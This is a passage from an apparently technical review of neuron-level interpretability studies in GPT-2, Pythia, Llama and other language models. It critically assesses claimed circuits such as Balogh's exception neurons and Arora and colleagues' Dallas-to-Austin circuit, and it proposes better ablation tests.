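*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author paper that may not have been peer reviewed, describes the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small as a routing program with 27 named neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most ordinary text. Neuron 2123, an "exception" neuron, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, where the next word is hard to predict. It belongs to a set of 20 that Balogh calls the exception handler, made up of five "core" neurons that push the prediction towards words such as "the", ten that suppress wrong candidates and five that detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

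The exception neuron can't "route" tokens down different paths within its layer, because neurons in one layer don't receive each other's outputs. Setting it to zero changes perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, by less than 0.1%. Balogh accepts this and calls the program diagnostic, not causal. The exception neuron would then indicate a state that the layer's shared input already determines. The paper doesn't test the consensus neurons by removing them.

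Balogh's main evidence for two regimes is how the whole layer changes the correct token's probability. When none of the seven consensus neurons is active, the layer raises this probability by 0.187 on average. The increase shrinks as more of them become active, to 0.014 with four. With five active, the layer lowers the probability by 0.004, and with all seven, by 0.020. Balogh concludes that the layer makes predictions worse when consensus is high.

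A layer that flattened all predictions could produce the same crossover. Before the layer acts, the model's top token has an average probability of 0.249 when all seven neurons are active and 0.057 when none is, and flattening does the most harm where the prediction is already good. Probability is also a poor measure of harm, because training minimises a loss that depends on log-probability. Lowering the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the loss by 0.06 nats, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers the loss by 1.10. Even with all seven active, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place only 3,530 times.

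The evidence that the five core neurons act as one unit is also weak. Balogh measures the overlap between two neurons as the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. This reaches 0.998 on exception tokens, but two unrelated neurons would also score 0.998 if each were active on 99.9% of those tokens. The paper gives the core neurons' rates only as 90% to 100%, which doesn't rule this out. Its figures for some other neurons conflict. For example, neuron 584 is active on at least 35% of exception tokens in one table and 8.3% in another.

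Removing neurons gives more direct evidence. Perplexity rises by 2.1% without all 20 exception neurons. It rises by 0.2% without the core alone and by 1.3% without only the ten neurons that suppress candidates, and it falls by 0.3% without only the boundary neurons. The joint increase is larger than the sum of these separate changes, which could mean that the sets partly compensate for one another. However, the uncertainty is large enough that the effects might add up, and Balogh doesn't compare them with the effects of removing random sets.

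Balogh also argues that only the last layer has this structure, because an automatic search found nothing like it in the other eleven. But the same search failed to find the known structure in the last layer, where its highest overlap was 0.123, so it can't show that earlier layers lack it. Balogh predicts that deeper models have the same structure in their last layers, but tests only GPT-2 Small, on Wikipedia text.

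Some of the named neurons may already have a simpler explanation. Neurons 2123 and 2910 in the core, and 584 and 2378 among the ten that suppress candidates, have the same numbers as four entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in this layer. Neither paper makes the comparison. If they are the same neurons, that would help explain why the core accounts for 54% of the output, measured by length, on what Balogh calls the exception path, but hardly affects perplexity. Large writes into the null space change the model's confidence, and the gains on wrong predictions offset the losses on right ones.

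An experiment with factual prompts also fits this explanation. For each of 20 prompts, Balogh removed the 20 last-layer neurons with the highest attribution scores. On average, about seven of the 20 were among the 27 named neurons, and neuron 2910 was removed for at least 16 prompts. The right answer's probability rose by 8 percentage points on average, as expected if some of these neurons flatten predictions that are already correct.

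## Neurons that prepare what later neurons read

Neurons in the last layer can adjust the same logits but can't use each other's output. An early neuron, however, may write information that a neuron in a later layer uses. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for example, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the neurons behind this answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then altered some of them to see how the answer changed.

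### From Dallas to Austin

This is the circuit of 257 neurons mentioned earlier. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 of its neurons into six groups by hand. These groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 for the same kind of question. Their study used a different model, and transcoder features instead of neurons.

| Cluster | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
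| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

These names fit the neurons loosely. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words that end in "un".

Arora and colleagues tested the clusters by steering them, which means multiplying every activation in a cluster by the same factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the cluster, and a negative factor reverses what it writes. They chose one factor between −4 and 4 for each cluster. Steering any cluster except "state" changed the model's top prediction, and the changes fit the clusters' names. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model still named a state capital, but not the capital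 of Texas.

They then took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, number 8079 in layer 23, and steered it alone on 50 questions about state capitals, using factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this changed the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Suppressing "Texas" makes the model name a different state's capital. Steering neuron 8079 leaves the model with the right state, but it no longer gives that state's capital. This suggests that one branch works out the state and another determines what kind of answer the question needs, with both required to produce "Austin". Arora and colleagues take neuron 8079 as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally, but the neuron may only signal that the answer should be a capital, leaving later neurons to combine that signal with the state.

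A neuron can only receive input from earlier layers, so the "Dallas" neuron in layer 5 could feed the "Texas" neuron in layer 6, and the "say Austin" neurons could read from all the other clusters. But the "say a capital" neuron in layer 17 can't depend on the "Texas" neuron in layer 21, so the six clusters can't be six successive steps.

### Steering a cluster is not testing a link

The experiment shows that five clusters can influence the answer. The arrows between clusters are based on link scores, because Arora and colleagues steered the clusters and not the connections. To test whether "Dallas" acts through "Texas", one could suppress the "Dallas" neurons and check whether the "Texas" neurons become less active. The next step would be to keep "Dallas" suppressed while holding the "Texas" neurons at their normal activations. If the model answers "Austin" again, the effect of "Dallas"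 passes through "Texas".

Choosing a separate factor for each cluster makes it easier to find one that changes the answer. A factor of −4 also does far more than remove the neurons' output, since it reverses the sign and makes the output four times as large. Steering random sets of neurons from the same layers, with the same freedom to choose the factor, would show how often such changes occur by chance. The test of neuron 8079 is stronger because its factors stay closer to normal and the result holds for most of the 50 questions, not just the one about Dallas.

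Choosing the neurons by hand also limits the result. Arora and colleagues knew from the earlier study which categories to expect, and some of the other 234 neurons might do the same jobs in ways that are harder to recognize, or do jobs outside the six categories. They also excluded 12 neurons from the trace because those neurons appeared in every dataset and at many tokens. These 12 stayed active during the steering, so the circuit may depend on them even though they carry no information about Texas.

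The "state" cluster may matter too. "Austin" can become much less probable and still be the model's top prediction. Other neurons may carry the same information, or "Dallas" and "capital" together may be enough to suggest the answer.

### A neuron for German text

In the Dallas question, one set of neurons supplies a fact that another set needs. Other neurons supply a context that changes how later layers treat the same words. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in Pythia 70M, a six-layer model with ungated neurons. Neuron 669 in layer 3 is active on German text. Its activation alone separates German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

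When Quirke and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at its average on English text, the model's loss on German rose by more than 10%. To measure the neuron's direct effect, they fixed it again but held the outputs of all later layers at their values from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own output could change the prediction. To measure its indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and set the later layers' outputs to their values from the run in which it was fixed.

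The neuron has two large effects. It directly raises the logits of common German tokens, and it affects how later layers complete German trigrams (three-token sequences). On 189 selected trigrams, holding the neuron's activation fixed more than doubled the loss, and the increase came through the later layers.

A later neuron without a gate can depend on context in this way because its activation function acts as a threshold. Suppose its constant is −4, the German signal adds 3 to its reading, and the first two tokens of a trigram together add another 3. With only the signal or only the two tokens, the reading is −1 and the activation is about −0.16. With both, the reading is 2 and the activation is about 1.95, so the neuron promotes the third token only in German text.

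The earlier half of this circuit is one neuron, but the later half probably doesn't consist of single neurons, and its computation may be spread over many. Although Quirke and colleagues describe late-layer neurons that recognise trigrams, they note that the trigram components don't line up with individual neurons.

The size of the effect also depends on two choices. Quirke and colleagues selected trigrams with large indirect effects, and they say the result doesn't describe trigrams in general. They also replaced the German activation with an English one rather than a neutral value, so some of the damage may come from a false signal that the text is English, and not just from losing the signal that it is German.

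### The parts formed before the link

Pythia's developers saved checkpoints of the model throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part of the mechanism appeared. By about the tenth checkpoint, the model had learned to complete the German trigrams, and neuron 669 had begun to detect German. The model hardly depended on the neuron to complete the trigrams until around the thirtieth checkpoint. That dependence then grew for the rest of training, while the loss on the trigrams barely improved.

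The model thus came to depend on the neuron for something it could previously do without it. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the link reduces interference. Non-German text may partly activate a trigram component by accident, and requiring the German signal would prevent this. If so, the benefit should appear in text that isn't German, which would explain why the loss on German trigrams didn't fall, but they didn't test this.

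The training record also shows that later layers may not use a signal that a neuron carries. At some point in training, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most soon stopped doing so, and fixing their activations one neuron at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss.

### Context gathered by attention heads

A neuron can detect the language or style of a text only if information from earlier tokens reaches the token it is processing. In the first layer, attention heads must move this information, because no neurons come before the first MLP. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) worked out from the weights how six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small supply context to the neurons in that layer.

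These heads spread their attention over much of the preceding text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. To get its attention weights, a head divides each token's score by a total over all the tokens. For these six heads, the total varies little between ordinary texts when the current token and its position stay the same. Gibson measured it once, on a single calibration text, and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on a neuron then becomes a simple sum:

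effect ≈ Σ (weight for the token's position) × (fixed contribution of that token)

Each earlier token pushes the neuron up or down by a fixed amount, scaled by how far back it is. One "colour" makes little difference, but many British spellings add up. Gibson could find out what a neuron responds to by listing the tokens with the largest contributions, instead of searching a large body of text for examples.

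Gibson did this for the current token "the" in the middle of GPT-2's context window and found over a hundred context-sensitive neurons. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC" push it one way, and "favor", "color", "center" and "Texas" push it the other.

Splitting each head's attention into a part for position and a part for content puts about 5% of the attention on the wrong tokens, which should matter little for a neuron that adds up contributions from hundreds of tokens. Treating the total as constant is riskier for unusual text such as computer code, where common words like "the" are rare and the total for some heads is far from its usual value.

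The sum describes what neuron 704 reads but not what its output does. Later neurons may use that output to choose between "colour" and "color". Researchers could test this with Quirke and colleagues' method by fixing neuron 704 at its average value on American text while the model reads British text, then measuring how much of the resulting change in the prediction passes through later layers.

### Query and value neurons in factual recall

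Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that activate other neurons when a model recalls a fact. They used questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and studied GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They call a neuron a value neuron if its write directly makes the answer more likely:

value score = log p(answer | x + v) − log p(answer | x)

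Here v is the neuron's write, x is the stream before it, and the unembedding matrix converts each into probabilities. A query neuron need not favour the answer at all. It matters because its write activates a value neuron B:

query score = v · w_in(B)

This score is the virtual weight between the two neurons multiplied by the query neuron's activation. It indicates how much the query neuron could affect B, not how much B's activation actually changed. The formula has only one reading weight, which matches the neurons in GPT2-large, but the gated neurons in Llama-7B have two.

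Yu and Ananiadou also count the coordinates inside attention heads as neurons. By their scores, MLP neurons in early and middle layers mainly activate coordinates in deeper attention heads, which then activate the MLP value neurons in the deep layers, so one MLP neuron usually affects another through attention. One value neuron in GPT2-large makes the names of countries such as Chile, Finland and Ireland more likely. The query neurons were mostly hard to interpret, as expected if they write signals for later components rather than words.

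Both groups were tested by removing the highest-scoring members for each question. Removing 100 MLP value neurons and 200 attention coordinates lowered the answer's probability by more than 99% in both models. Removing 1,000 early MLP query neurons lowered it by 95%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by about 1% or less.

This confirms that the query neurons affect the answer, but not that they do so by activating value neurons. Removing 1,000 important early neurons could disrupt how the model processes the whole question. Random neurons are also a weak control. As with the "Dallas" and "Texas" clusters, a better test would restore the value neurons' activations while keeping the query neurons off, and check whether the answer returns.

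The results also suggest that neurons act as query neurons on particular questions rather than forming a fixed class. Yu and Ananiadou took the top 300 neurons for each question and counted how many recurred in more than half the questions of the same kind. In Llama-7B, an average of 14.1% of the value neurons and 5.2% of the query neurons recurred this often. For questions about capitals, only one of the 300 query neurons did. Some neurons score highly in both roles on the same question.

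It is also unclear how much factual knowledge value neurons store. Balogh argues that neurons with high attribution scores in the last layer of GPT-2 Small don't store facts, partly because eight of them rank among the top 20 in at least 16 of 20 unrelated factual prompts. Removing the top-ranked neurons made the right answers more likely, whereas removing attention heads lowered the probability of those answers by 1.4 percentage points. Balogh concludes that the facts arrive through attention.

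Yu and Ananiadou found the opposite effect. Removing the ten MLP neurons with the highest value scores lowered the answer's probability from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Both results can be right, because these ten neurons can come from any layer, while Balogh's come only from the last layer of a smaller model. A neuron might also raise the answer's logit by converting information that attention has already delivered, without storing the fact itself.

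### Query neurons in two-step questions

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extends this account to questions with a hidden intermediate step, like "Texas" in the Dallas question. It proposes that neurons for the intermediate answer serve as query neurons, which activate the value neurons for the final answer. The study covers GPT-J and Qwen3-8B.

In the paper's clearest experiment, which concerns single facts, Yang and colleagues set to zero the 1% of neurons that mattered most for one kind of fact, such as nationality or capital. Accuracy on questions about that kind of fact fell by over 90%. Setting random neurons to zero lowered it by 9.47% in GPT-J and 8.19% in Qwen3-8B. The experiment shows that a small share of neurons is necessary for answering questions about a kind of fact, but it does not show the order in which those neurons act.

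The evidence for a chain comes mainly from editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to replace one fact with another. The edited model should also use the new fact in two-step questions. Yang and colleagues edited both the layers with important query neurons and those with important value neurons. They report that this beat the best earlier method by 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the query layers lowered performance by 16.51%, and leaving out the value layers by 40.45%.

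These results fit a chain from query neurons to value neurons, but they would also fit the two groups contributing separately to the answer, since editing both should then work better than editing either alone. The layer rankings also need checking. For two of the eight kinds of fact in GPT-J, languages and sports teams, the paper lists the same top nine layers in the same order for MLP and attention. This is an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying error.

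### Enrichment early, depletion late

These studies each follow one behaviour, whereas Gerstner and Schütze propose a division of labour across the whole network. They base this on their finding that conditional enrichment neurons are most common in the early and middle layers, and depletion neurons in the last few.

The proposal builds on two earlier accounts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and others described how models recall facts. In an early step they called enrichment, the model adds related concepts to the stream. Lad and colleagues divided a network's work into stages, including "feature engineering" in earlier layers and "residual sharpening" at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons carry out much of the feature engineering, and depletion neurons carry out the residual sharpening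 by removing attributes that the next token doesn't need.

In the Dallas question, an enrichment neuron might read "Dallas" and add "Texas". After later neurons had used "Texas" to find "Austin", a depletion neuron might remove "Texas" so that the model didn't answer with the state. This example only illustrates the hypothesis, as nobody appears to have found these two neurons.

The main support is that the classes occur at the right depths. This is weak evidence because any class common in the early and middle layers would match the first stage equally well. Even in the layers of Llama-3.2-3B with the most enrichment neurons, about half the neurons write along neither of the directions they read, and these could be the neurons that add related concepts. Aligned weights also don't establish whether a neuron adds a related concept or repeats the one it reads. The enrichment neurons in Gerstner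 and Schütze's late-layer examples seem to repeat it.

### What would confirm the hypothesis

Gerstner and Schütze planned to test their proposal with ablations. In what seems to be the closest published experiment, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative region of Swish, but this affected neurons of every class, and they didn't measure the recall of related concepts. Because a closed gate reverses what a neuron does, a test of the proposal should also treat open and closed gates separately.

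Researchers could test the enrichment stage by fixing the conditional enrichment neurons in the early and middle layers at their average activations, only at the token that names the subject, such as "Ireland". They would then measure how strongly the stream at that token still points to related concepts such as "Dublin", and how often the model recalls them. They should compare the results with those from fixing equally active neurons in the same layers that write along neither direction they read. If fixing either set reduced both measures equally, the enrichment class would have no special role in this stage.

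For the sharpening stage, researchers would hold the late depletion neurons fixed and look for concepts that were useful earlier but don't belong in the answer. "Texas" should then stay prominent at the end of the Dallas question, and the model should become more likely to say it. A general rise in the loss wouldn't be enough evidence, since removing many late neurons of any class might cause one.

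Both tests could succeed even if the two classes never affect each other. To show that one prepares what the other reads, researchers would also have to remove the enrichment neurons and measure how the depletion neurons respond. If depletion neurons clear away what enrichment neurons added, then without the enrichment neurons they should be less active, and removing them should have less effect than it does in the intact model. The factorial test described earlier measures the second of these changes.

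Starting with the Texas circuit would take less work, because Gerstner and Schütze have already classified the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the model the Instruct version is based on. Looking up the 23 selected neurons in their classification would show whether the ones for Dallas and Texas in layers 5 and 6 are enrichment neurons, as the hypothesis suggests. So few neurons couldn't confirm or refute the hypothesis, but the result would show which links in the circuit to test first.
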